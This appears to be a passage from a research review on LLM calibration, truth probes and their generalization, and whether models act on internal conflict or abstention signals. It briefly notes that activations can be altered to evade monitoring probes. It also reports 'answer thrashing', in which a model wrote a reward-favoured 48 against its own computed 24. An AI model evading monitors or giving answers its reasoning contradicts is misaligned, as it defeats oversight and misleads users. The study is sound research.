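*Unsure but Certain* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) measured both calibration and internal detection in LLaDA 8B, a diffusion language model, which starts with a masked answer and fills it in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. On 400 mathematics problems, swapping characters to create typos reduced accuracy from 56.0% to 37.3%, while average confidence fell only from 0.988 to 0.982. A probe on the activations distinguished clean prompts from misspelled ones with a score of at least 0.996, where 1 is perfect, though a spell-checker might do nearly as well. LLaDA was therefore badly calibrated even though its activations separated the two kinds of prompt.

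The table compares several scores on the prompts with typos. The AUROC is for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

| Score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA's confidence | 0.610 | 0.575 |
| The same, after temperature scaling | 0.133 | 0.575 |
| Typo detector | 0.012 | 0.533 |
| Probe on the answer's activations | 0.123 | 0.665 |
| Agreement with ten more sampled answers | 0.117 | 0.842 |

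The typo detector has by far the best calibration and the worst AUROC. Every prompt in this test contains typos, so the detector probably gives nearly all of them the same score. Fitting that score to 200 labelled prompts would bring it close to the model's overall accuracy, like the constant 74% in the first example.

Yadav and colleagues give a different explanation, that a score for the input can't rank answers because it stays the same whatever the model answers. But AUROC compares answers to different questions, and a score for the input can indicate which questions are harder. In another of their tests, a probe limited to the prompt's activations reached an AUROC of 0.647. On an even mix of clean prompts and prompts with typos, a perfect typo detector would also predict right answers better than chance, but with an AUROC of only about 0.59.

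Llama 3 8B, which generates text from left to right rather than by diffusion, was also poorly calibrated on prompts with typos, with an ECE of 0.576. A probe on its answers raised the AUROC from 0.628 to 0.721.

### Ambiguity directions and DART

Nikas and colleagues tried to use an internal signal of ambiguity to improve calibration. They paired ambiguous sentences with rewrites that settle the meaning. For example, "John and Anna are married" became "John and Anna are married to each other" in one pair and "John and Anna are both married" in another. They divided 907 training pairs into four types of ambiguity and computed a difference-in-means direction for each type and layer. The rewrites often add words, so these directions may partly reflect length. Every sentence appeared in a prompt that asked whether it was ambiguous, and the directions might be weaker without that question.

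To test the directions, the researchers measured how strongly a model preferred to call a sentence ambiguous:

preference = log P("Yes") − log P("No")

For each sentence, the researchers subtracted the preference after steering towards "clear" from the preference after steering towards "ambiguous". Selectivity is this difference for ambiguous sentences minus the difference for their rewrites, so differences of 3 and 2 would give a selectivity of 1. Selectivity was generally highest in the lower-middle layers, but the researchers call the effect weak. Steering only occasionally improved calibration. In one example, it made a model label the phrase "the current Dalai Lama" slightly ambiguous and lower its confidence from 5 to 4 out of 5, but the model's explanation cited a nonexistent fifteenth Dalai Lama.

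They therefore developed a fine-tuning method, DART, which favors changes along the ambiguity directions. For each training question, it minimizes

loss = (1 − λ) × (−log P(correct answer)) + λ × ‖(I − P)(h − h₀)‖²

Here h₀ and h are the activations at one layer in the original and the fine-tuned model, P projects onto the space spanned by the four ambiguity directions, and λ is the probability that the fine-tuned model gives the correct answer. For example, if each activation had two numbers and the space covered only the first, a change of (3, 0) would add no penalty, while a change of (3, 1) would add a penalty of λ. The method only loosely confines changes to this space, because the penalty applies at a single layer and is small for questions the model gets wrong.

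The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B on AmbigQA. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, and DART adds a penalty to LoRA training. The calibration error is a smoothed version of ECE.

| Method | Calibration error | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.543 | 0.554 |
| Steering | 0.458 | 0.504 |
| LoRA | 0.127 | 0.628 |
| DART with random directions | 0.136 | 0.614 |
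| DART with ambiguity directions | 0.090 | 0.596 |

Most of the improvement in calibration came from fine-tuning itself. Ordinary LoRA removed 0.416 of the calibration error, and DART removed another 0.037. The ambiguity directions did better than random ones, so they seem to have a specific connection to confidence. However, DART and LoRA scored almost the same (0.778 and 0.777) on a measure of how useful the confidence is for decisions, and DART's answers had a lower F1. Nikas and colleagues caution that the directions may not represent ambiguity itself, and acknowledge that they did not compare the directions with ones for uncertainty or difficulty.

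The experiment does not settle whether models flag unfamiliar inputs internally. The researchers deliberately left out uncertainty due to missing knowledge, because models differ in what they know. The question about the coach of Forest Green Rovers, for example, is unambiguous even for a model that has never seen the answer. A probe that Hager and colleagues trained on ambiguous questions also failed to recognize Llama's wrong answers to difficult science questions.

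DART's better calibration isn't evidence that it helps models separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones either. The original models were mostly overconfident, so much of the gain could have come from lowering confidence on every question, as when a model's confidence drops from 95% on every question to 74% on every question. Testing whether DART helps with unfamiliar inputs would require measuring how well activations and confidence separate them from familiar ones before and after the fine-tuning.

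## Does a probe still work on inputs unlike its training data?

A probe is itself a trained model, so it is most likely to fail on unfamiliar inputs, where an operator most needs its warning. ELCD, for example, raised more false alarms on constraint types missing from its training data. Most research on this problem concerns probes that predict whether a model's answer is wrong. Probes that detect conflicting inputs have been tested far less on unfamiliar data.

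### Five steps away from the training data

Stacey and colleagues trained over 2,000 probes with ProbeDrift, their framework for testing how well probes work on new data. They kept the test dataset and the number of training examples (1,800) fixed and changed where the training examples came from. For a test on TriviaQA, they trained one probe on TriviaQA itself, a second on a mixture of nine other datasets, a third on medical questions, a fourth on three summarization datasets, and a fifth only on summaries of chats.

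They scored the probes with the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). Suppose an operator discards a model's answers one by one, starting with the least certain, and records the average correctness of the answers that remain. The area under this curve is larger when the wrong answers go first. PRR compares it with the areas for random discarding and for a perfect ranking:

PRR = (area for the probe − area for random order) / (area for perfect order − area for random order)

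If a model gives three right answers and one wrong one, discarding the wrong answer first leaves accuracies of 0.75, 1, 1 and 1 as answers are removed, which average 0.94. Discarding answers in random order gives 0.75 on average. A probe that discards the wrong answer second gets 0.75, 0.67, 1 and 1, which average 0.85. This is about 56% of the way from random to perfect, so the probe's prediction rejection ratio (PRR) is about 0.56. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one scores 0 on average, and a ranking worse than random scores below 0. Unlike AUROC, PRR also works when answers can be partly correct.

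The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over three datasets with short answers (about two words) and three with long ones (about 38 words). Sequence probability is the probability the model assigned to its whole answer.

| Training data | Middle-layer probe, short | Last-layer probe, short | Sequence probability, short | Middle-layer probe, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
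| Nine other datasets, mixed tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.04 |

Sequence probability needs no training data, so its score stays at 0.57 whatever data the probe was trained on. The probe beats it only when the training and test data come from the same dataset. In Gemma 2 9B, the middle-layer probe scored lower than sequence probability even on the same dataset (0.58 versus 0.64). On long answers, sequence probability was no better than guessing in either model, so an operator would have no good fallback there.

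The five steps are only roughly in order of difficulty. On short answers, training on a single question-answering dataset worked less well than training on summaries, perhaps because the dataset contained only medical questions. Small differences in the table mean little, since the main results use one random seed. In a smaller version of the test, the different-task score was 0.30 with one seed and averaged 0.22 over five.

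Density-based scores had the same problem. They measure the Mahalanobis distance between an answer's activations and those of selected training examples, and a small regression turns the distances from all layers into an uncertainty score. On short answers from Llama, this method scored 0.30 on familiar data and 0.35 on a held-out dataset, but between −0.15 and 0.21 in the three harder settings. The distance also depends on the training examples, so a correct answer to a new kind of question can be as far from them as a wrong one. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) adapts two other scores, designed to detect unfamiliar inputs, to flag wrong answers. It reports that they were competitive on TruthfulQA with methods that use a single answer.

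### Has the information vanished, or has its direction changed?

A probe could fail on new data because the activations no longer contain the information, or because they contain it along a different direction. Suppose right answers raise the first number of an activation by 1 in trivia questions and the second number by 1 in mathematics. A probe trained on trivia learns the direction (1, 0) and detects nothing in mathematics, but a probe retrained on mathematics learns (0, 1) and works. Retraining would also fail if the activations no longer contained the information.

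Probes usually work on a new kind of input after being retrained on it. Stacey and colleagues fitted a simple regression to Llama's activations and correlated its predictions with the correctness of new TriviaQA answers. The correlation was 0.54 when the regression was trained on TriviaQA and 0.27 when it was trained on a different task. For PubmedQA, a dataset of biomedical questions with long answers, the corresponding correlations were 0.35 and −0.09. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast in 11 models. Probes reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 on new TruthfulQA questions, but 0.39 to 0.66 when trained on one dataset and tested on another.

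*Representations in Motion* (2026) compares ordinary prompts with prompts that lead a model to lie or to agree with a mistaken user. True and false statements remained separable under both kinds of prompt, but in later layers the directions that separated them became nearly opposite. A probe trained on the ordinary prompts would then rank statements backward under the others.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that a much smaller change to the input can reverse a probe's predictions. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" classified such statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. When the statements included "not", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had AUROCs close to 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers classified both kinds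 correctly.

However, successful retraining does not prove that the first probe detected correctness, because it may have used a cue that exists only in its own dataset. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found such a cue in RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied documents. Llama 2 7B made unsupported claims in 86% of its texts written from structured data, compared with 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. A rule that flagged every structured-data text reached an AUROC of 0.71, close to the 0.75 of the best published detector in their comparison. A variant of that detector scored 0.73 on the whole collection but only 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58 within the three tasks. A linear probe could identify the structured-data prompts perfectly, so any detector trained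 on these activations could use the same shortcut.

### Are truth directions for different tasks orthogonal?

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, compared the directions that probes learn on different tasks. Three models answered questions from seven datasets on general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. Another language model marked the answers, and the researchers trained a logistic regression probe on each dataset. The main results use activations from the last layer of Qwen2.5 7B at the token that ends the answer.

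Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The exception was the pair trained on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two sets of general-knowledge questions. Their cosine similarity was above 0.7, and each probe worked well on the other's dataset. Across all pairs, cosine similarity correlated at 0.59 with how well a probe transferred. When the researchers limited each probe to a small subset of the numbers in an activation, most pairs had less than 15% of those numbers in common. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) also reports nearly orthogonal directions for different types of task.

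"Orthogonal" is a strong word for these results, since a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of only 60 degrees. As with Miao and Ungar's probes, even a low cosine doesn't mean that the probes' scores disagree. Nor does a small overlap between sparse probes, since each may keep a different one of two nearly identical numbers.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, therefore use a different measure of similarity:

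similarity = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) × √(bᵀΣb))

In Llama 3.3 70B, the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine between their directions. This correlation is the same cosine weighted by the covariance of the test activations. The close fit is not very surprising, because if one probe is accurate on a dataset, another that ranks the examples in nearly the same order must be accurate too. The measure also requires a probe trained on the new data, so it is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them.

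Ying and colleagues trained probes on true and false statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The probes transferred well between these topics, but reached an AUROC of only about 0.55 when a model changed its answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the kinds of data did well on each, which the researchers take as evidence for a general truth direction as well as more specific ones.

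A probe trained jointly on several tasks could also succeed on them without finding a general direction. Suppose an activation has three numbers, and correctness raises only the first in one task and only the second in another. The direction (1, 1, 0) works for both tasks but fails on a third where correctness raises only the third number. Azizian and colleagues' results are consistent with this. A probe trained on all seven datasets performed about as well as the sum of seven separately trained probes, and only slightly worse than a separate probe for each task. When they left the test task out of training, performance dropped substantially. Ying and colleagues also suggest that their general direction may be a sum of specific ones. In either case, a probe's success on all its training tasks is weak evidence that it will be accurate on a new one.

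### What makes probes more robust

Several choices that hardly matter on familiar data make a large difference on new data. The table shows how the middle-layer probe's PRR changed in three such comparisons from ProbeDrift, and how it changed when the researchers only added more data. The first two rows are averages over six models, and the others are for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Change | Same dataset | Held-out dataset | Different task |
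|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer instead of last | 0.55 → 0.59 | 0.21 → 0.27 | 0.05 → 0.20 |
| Average over the answer's tokens instead of the last token | 0.57 → 0.59 | 0.27 → 0.27 | 0.08 → 0.20 |
| Labels from a language model, short answers | 0.69 → 0.66 | 0.52 → 0.56 | 0.35 → 0.36 |
| Four times as much training data | 0.59 → 0.62 | 0.36 → 0.40 | 0.30 → 0.32 |

Testing only on data similar to the probe's training data would give little reason to prefer the middle layer or the average. More complex probe architectures did not help much.

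Labels matter most for long answers. The standard labels in ProbeDrift came from AlignScore, a small model that estimates whether an answer is factually consistent with a reference answer. On PubmedQA, AlignScore scored bare "yes" or "no" answers low, so a probe trained on these labels may partly detect whether an answer includes an explanation. When GPT-5 provided the labels for both training and testing, the probe scored 0.69 on familiar data, 0.31 on a held-out dataset and 0.46 on a different task. But the same probe scored −0.08 even on familiar data when tested against AlignScore labels. Some of the drop on long answers, from 0.32 to 0.03, may therefore come from unreliable labels rather than from the activations.

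More varied training data also helps. The mixture of nine datasets gave 0.46 on short answers, better than any narrower set of unfamiliar data. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) made an early case for this approach, using more than 40 datasets. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, joint training raised AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters.

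If an operator knows what the new inputs look like, labelling a few of them may be the easiest fix. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* reports that about 50 labelled examples were enough to estimate a direction.

Another approach adds features that mean the same thing in every dataset. Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, call these data-agnostic features. For short answers, they gave the probe four numbers along with the activations: the average and maximum token surprise, and the average and maximum entropy. Accuracy on new datasets rose in 33 of 36 comparisons. For a probe trained on SQuAD and tested on TriviaQA with Llama 2 7B, it rose from 63.5% to 71.6%. The gains were small or absent in some transfers involving commonsense questions, apparently because the trained probe gave the added features too little weight.

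One density-based probe in ProbeDrift received sequence probability as an extra input, but its PRR on short answers still fell from 0.60 to 0.21 in the last setting. Sequence probability alone would have scored 0.57. A probe learns from its training data how much weight to give each input, and those weights can be wrong on other data.

Stacey and colleagues' hybrid back-off rule sets the weights without training. It ranks the new input's Mahalanobis distance among the distances of the N training examples and divides the rank by N + 1 to get R. The weights are

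weight of sequence probability = R + 0.5 if R ≤ 0.5, otherwise 1

weight of the probe = 1 − weight of sequence probability

For an input with R = 0.2, the rule gives sequence probability a weight of 0.7 and the probe a weight of 0.3. It gives the probe no weight when an input is more unusual than half of the training examples.

On short answers from Llama, the rule scored 0.66 on familiar data and 0.61 on a held-out dataset, better than either score alone. In the three harder settings it scored 0.57, the same as sequence probability, because it no longer used the probe. This is sensible, but it means the activations only helped decide whether to use the probe. On long answers, where sequence probability doesn't work, the rule reduced the score on familiar data from 0.32 to 0.20. It also ranks each score against the rest of the test set, so it needs a stored set of earlier scores to handle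 inputs one at a time.

Stricter thresholds are a poor substitute for a better probe. Azizian and colleagues used conformal prediction to try to keep a probe from accepting more than 30% of wrong answers on a new task. The probe accepted 25% on average, but 47% or more in the worst fifth of cases, because data from a new task break the assumption behind conformal prediction's guarantee. A more cautious version accepted 9% of wrong answers on average, but only 24% of right ones.

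### Studies that report good transfer

Some papers report that their probes transfer well, but these papers often test smaller changes. Stacey and colleagues surveyed 13 papers that tested probes on unfamiliar data and found no two that used the same combination of datasets. Seven of the 13 tested only one type of shift. Seven reported that their method beat the alternatives on unfamiliar data, but only three of these compared it with a score based on output probabilities, the hardest baseline to beat in ProbeDrift.

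Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) recently reported a positive result in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*. They added the word "True" or "False" after a model's answer and trained a probe to predict whether the word fit. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so the probe couldn't infer the label from an answer's length or style. They trained probes on TriviaQA for three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, then tested the probes on two other datasets. AUROCs were 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects. Ordinary probes for right and wrong answers did worse in five of the six comparisons.

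The design removes a confound, but all three datasets consist of short factual questions, so the shift is small compared with the shift a probe faces when it is trained on summaries. The two kinds of probe also used activations from different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. In two of the three models, the new probes barely worked or failed when the researchers left out the added word. A monitor would therefore have to run the model again on each answer with the word attached.

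A probe can also transfer better from one dataset to another than in the reverse direction. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) describes probes for a model's verification of its own answers. A probe trained on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, reached an AUROC of 0.934 on TriviaQA, but one trained on TriviaQA reached 0.587 on MNLI. Transfer also varies by model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, correctness probes for a Llama model kept 81% of their advantage over guessing the most common label when tested on other datasets, while those for Gemma and Qwen models lost all of it.

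Stacey and colleagues also retested published probes that detect invented names and other details in long texts. Although these probes were trained on 10,000 examples, they scored 0.38 on short answers and −0.02 on long ones. The retest treated each answer as a single name or detail, though the probes weren't designed to be used that way, so the low scores don't refute the original claims.

All of these tests change the task or the dataset, and none involves someone trying to evade the probe. Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception may evade even detectors trained on very varied data. Someone with enough access to a model can also alter its activations so that a probe misses what it should detect.

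## Does the model act on the signal or report it?

Users see a model's answers but not its activations. A model might follow one of two conflicting instructions without mentioning the conflict, or it might describe a problem at length and then answer as if it did not exist. Researchers have to compare activations with outputs to tell whether a signal affects what users see, but several of the best-known studies record only outputs.

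### Conflicts that models mention only when asked

In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) tested five small or mid-sized models with eight pairs of opposing personas, such as a risk-seeking and a risk-averse one. Each system prompt contained one pair, with both personas given equal rank. The researchers gave each model ordinary tasks, such as advising on whether to bet a day's income on a horse race, and also asked it directly whether the two personas were compatible. Another language model classified the responses.

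| Prompt | States that the personas are incompatible | Mentions only a tension | Mentions neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question about compatibility | 33% | 63% | 4% |
| Ordinary task | 7% | 43% | 50% |

The models raised the conflict in 96% of answers to the direct question but in only half of their task answers. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap. In 45% of task answers, the model followed one persona and dropped the other. Another 30% looked like compromises, but about a third of these still leaned to one side. When the personas were a buyer and a seller, 62% of the compromises favored the buyer, which a user could not easily notice.

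A model can often be both helpful and cautious without comment, so silence isn't always a fault. The 96% figure is also hard to interpret because every pair of personas in the study conflicted. A model that finds a tension between any two personas when asked would get the same result.

*ConInstruct* includes the missing control, requests without a conflict. It starts with 100 detailed requests, adds a contradictory requirement to some copies, and asks models whether each request contains a conflict. It scores the answers with F1, which here combines the share of conflicts a model found with the share of its reported conflicts that were real. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3%. About half the requests contained a conflict, so always answering "yes" would score about 67%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.9%, so its frequent mention of a tension in the persona study is weak evidence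 that it can tell conflicting instructions from compatible ones.

When the models were asked to carry out requests with one or two conflicts, Claude 4.5 Sonnet told the user about them in 45% of cases, more than any other model tested. GPT-4o simply wrote a response in 97.5% of cases. When the prompt also told GPT-4o to look for conflicts, it asked for clarification on 96% of requests with one conflict, but also on 40% of requests with none. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures were 84% and 22%. Telling models to look for conflicts makes them more likely to report one, whether or not it exists.

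Both studies read outputs, not activations, so they can't show whether a model represented the conflict internally when it answered without mentioning it.

### Unanswerable questions

An informal analysis measured Llama 3.1 8B's activations and behavior on SelfAware, a set of 3,369 questions. About 30% of them have no definite answer, for example because they concern the future or matters of opinion. A probe on the layer-15 activations at the end of the prompt distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy, but the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones.

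The model also declined 27% of the answerable questions, so its refusals did not separate the two groups. The unanswerable questions it answered lay slightly further towards the "unanswerable" end of the direction than those it declined, the opposite of what we would expect if refusals depended on that direction. Refusals may depend on something else, such as missing knowledge, since many of the answerable questions are trivia that a small model hasn't learned. Some apparent failures may also be reasonable answers, because a model can discuss a matter of opinion by describing several views. A 3-billion-parameter model classified which responses were refusals, and only 15 of its classifications were checked by hand.

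The probe's score is also less impressive than it looks. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) showed that a classifier using only the words of the question reaches an AUROC of 0.87 on SelfAware, whose answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources. Wagner then tested five models on CREPE, a set of real questions from one Reddit forum, some of which rest on a false assumption.

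| Predictor | AUROC, SelfAware | AUROC, CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Words of the question | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Classifier on output confidence | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |

Much of the near-perfect score on SelfAware therefore comes from how its creators built the dataset, but a moderate signal remains on CREPE. The gap between signal and behavior also remains, since Llama 3.1 8B explicitly challenged none of 120 false assumptions under an ordinary prompt. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found that a signal for unanswerable questions transfers well between datasets whose questions are unanswerable for the same reason, such as information missing from the question, but using this signal did not beat prompting workarounds.

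### Does confidence decide whether a model abstains?

If refusals don't depend on whether a question can be answered, they might depend on the model's confidence in its answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 factual questions. Models first chose among four answers, and the researchers recorded the probability each model gave its chosen answer. The models then saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and a prompt that urged caution.

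GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted these abstentions much better than the question's difficulty, its subject or how easily a search found relevant text. At a confidence of about 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain. Confidence still left most of the variation unexplained, with a pseudo-R² of 0.106 (1 would be perfect prediction).

The researchers then steered Gemma 3 27B. For each question it had answered correctly, they computed

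margin = probability of the best answer − probability of abstaining

They took the difference in mean activations between 25 high-margin questions and 25 low-margin ones, and added this direction or its opposite while the model processed 500 other questions. The model abstained on 28.2% of them without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with the strongest low-confidence steering and 53.7% with the strongest high-confidence steering.

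The effect is large, but the direction may not represent confidence alone. The margin includes the probability of abstaining, so the direction could partly represent "choose option 5", the option to abstain. The paper's mediation analysis, which tries to divide the effect among possible causes, has the same problem. It attributes 67% of the effect to probability moving between abstention and the real answers. But Gemma abstained whenever that was its most probable option, so this supposed cause is almost the same as the outcome. The researchers fitted the direction on prompts with a fifth option because steering directions should come from the context in which they are used. A direction fitted on prompts without that option would better test whether confidence comes first.

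The experiment also left out Llama 3.1 70B, which abstained on only 4% of questions, so the results cover only models that abstain fairly readily. Every question had a correct answer among its options. On CREPE, output confidence barely distinguished false assumptions from sound ones, so a model could abstain based on its confidence and still answer nearly every question that rests on a false assumption.

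### A score for conflict between two answers

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues studied how answers compete while a model reasons in writing. In a typical prompt, they told the model that, according to Encyclopedia Britannica, the capital of France is New York, and then asked for the capital. They copied activations from the model's reasoning into a separate run and had the model describe what each one represented. If the description named New York, they counted New York as present in that activation.

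A candidate's dominance at one position is the share of layers in which it is present. The paper calls the two candidates "beliefs", but this means only that they can guide the answer, not that the model accepts them as true. For dominances d₁ and d₂,

conflict = d₁ × d₂ × (1 − |d₁ − d₂|)

The conflict score is 0.36 if both are 0.6, but 0.018 if they are 0.9 and 0.1. The researchers averaged this score over the reasoning of Llama 3.3 70B and compared the lowest-conflict third of cases with the highest-conflict third. The table shows how often the model adopted the user's false suggestion.

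| Instruction in the prompt | Low conflict | High conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the user's input as authoritative | 39% | 53% |
| Trust your own knowledge over the user's | 11% | 7% |

The model followed the instruction more closely when the conflict was stronger, which Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues take as a sign that it may track conflict and adjust its behavior. A simpler explanation for the first row is that the outcome should move towards fifty-fifty when both candidates are strong, whatever the model does about the conflict. In the second row, this would raise adoption, but adoption fell by four percentage points. The case that the model uses a conflict signal therefore depends heavily on that drop, which is only a few answers, although the researchers report that the overall interaction is statistically significant. The score also comes from activations during written reasoning,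 so it may partly measure how much the text discusses both candidates.

Interventions give stronger evidence that a model's representations of possible answers influence the choice between them. Across two models and two tasks, strengthening the losing candidate shifted the balance between the answers in the intended direction in 67–85% of cases, where chance is 50%. This doesn't show that the model has a separate signal for conflict.

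The same paper tested whether models can report these internal states. Each model saw 30 prompts labelled 1, 2 or 3 according to how dominant a candidate had been in its own activations, with no explanation of the labels, and then labelled new prompts. Gemma 3 27B and Llama were right 42–54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and each predicted its own labels better than the other's. When the researchers added a representation of the false answer to Gemma's activations without changing the prompt, the share of "high" labels for that answer rose from 17% to 47%. The reports therefore depend partly on the activations, but they are imprecise and describe the strength of one candidate, not whether two candidates conflict.

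### Answer thrashing in Claude Opus 4.6

A model can also report a conflict and still give the wrong answer. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes "answer thrashing", in which the model's reasoning during training repeatedly switched between two answers. In one example, the correct answer to a geometry problem was 24, but an incorrect label had rewarded the model more for answering 48. Claude repeatedly calculated 24, wrote 48, and then wrote that this was a mistake. Its final response derived 24 but gave 48 as the answer.

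The researchers traced the answer 48 through the model's internal features and found that it depended on a "say 48" feature that was already active during the problem statement. When given the activation of a token in that statement, an activation oracle also described a classic problem whose standard answer is 48. Both results suggest that the model had memorized the rewarded answer, which then competed with the calculated one. This evidence comes from a single transcript. The system card says that thrashing often occurred on problems with incorrect labels, but not how often such labels led to it. Anthropic did not see distressed reasoning of this kind in ordinary pilot use.

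Several sparse autoencoder features were active during thrashing, including ones that researchers had labelled as representing panic and anxiety, admissions of error, and, in only some of the episodes, frustration. The panic feature was also active in many long stretches of reasoning that expressed no distress, and Anthropic estimates that it was genuinely active in about 0.5% of training episodes. The thrashing transcript contains exclamations and sentences in capitals, so the features may partly reflect its wording. Their activity isn't evidence that Claude felt panic, and none has been tested as a detector of conflict.

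### Why a readable signal may not change the answer

One explanation is that the signal reaches the output but is too weak. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. Just before the first word of the response, they computed

margin = score of the best token for answering − score of the best token for declining

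A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the information affected the output. Because the residual stream is a sum, the researchers could calculate how much each attention head and feed-forward network contributed to the margin. A small set of components mattered for the decision, and those promoting abstention tended to be in later layers than those promoting an answer.

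Amplifying the signal mostly exchanged one error for another, which suggests that the signal is not merely too weak. Multiplying the output of the abstention components by up to three lowered the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. A small classifier trained on the components' separate contributions declined only 12.7% of answerable questions and made the right decision 81% of the time, 12 percentage points more often than the models. The components therefore carry useful information that the models partly lose when they add the contributions together. The comparison favors the classifier, however, because it had labelled examples and a tuned threshold.

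When Nguyen and colleagues removed the components that promote answering, the models answered more often, so dividing the components into two opposing groups is also too simple.

Another explanation is that the signal has little connection to the decision. Wagner tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by adding an instruction to point out false assumptions instead of answering. The table compares using this instruction on every question with using it on 35% of them, chosen either at random or by a probe.

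| When the model gets the instruction | False assumptions challenged | Sound questions challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% |
| Always | 74% | 57% |
| On a random 35% | 26% | 20% |
| On the 35% chosen by the probe | 42% | 14% |

Even when asked, the model made little use of the difference that the probe could detect. Qwen2.5 7B made no use of the difference: when instructed, it challenged 76% of false assumptions and 78% of sound questions. Wagner writes that the probe roughly triples the precision of Llama's challenges, but by the usual definition, precision rises from 56% to 75% in this balanced test. In CREPE as a whole, where about a quarter of questions contain a false assumption, the same rates would raise precision from about 30% to 50%.

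An operator can therefore supply some of the missing connection between the internal signal and the response from outside the model. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) describes a similar approach for models that process images and text, which uses the internal signal to choose explicitly whether to answer or abstain before the model writes its response. The paper reports better decisions without excessive refusals.

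The signal may still have some connection to the model's behavior. For example, strong steering with latents for unfamiliar names can cause refusals, even though those latents have little effect at normal values. A readable signal can also be overridden, as the system prompt usually is in Llama 3.1 8B.

Training may be responsible if it rewards a guess more than an admission of ignorance. This could help explain why Llama 3.1 70B abstained on 4% of questions while the other models in the confidence study abstained on 27–82%, but those models differ in many other ways. Answer thrashing is more direct evidence that rewards can make a model give an answer that its own calculation contradicts, although the reward there favored one particular wrong answer, not answering in general. A trained reluctance to decline or object does not seem to be the whole explanation. If it were, prompts encouraging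 models to do so should have produced mostly justified objections, but they also produced many false alarms in both *ConInstruct* and Wagner's experiment.

The remaining possibility is that the probe reads something the model does not use. This seems the best explanation for much of Llama's gap on SelfAware, where a question's wording largely predicts its label and refusals don't follow the probe's direction. It is less convincing for CREPE, where wording predicts the label much less well. Ablation could test this directly.

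The evidence on conflicting instructions does not yet favor any of these explanations, because the studies that measured disclosure did not record activations. Researchers could run a tested conflict probe on the same prompts during ordinary tasks. A high score before an answer that doesn't mention the conflict would mean the information was present but the model didn't report it. A low score would suggest that models often don't compare the instructions until someone asks.
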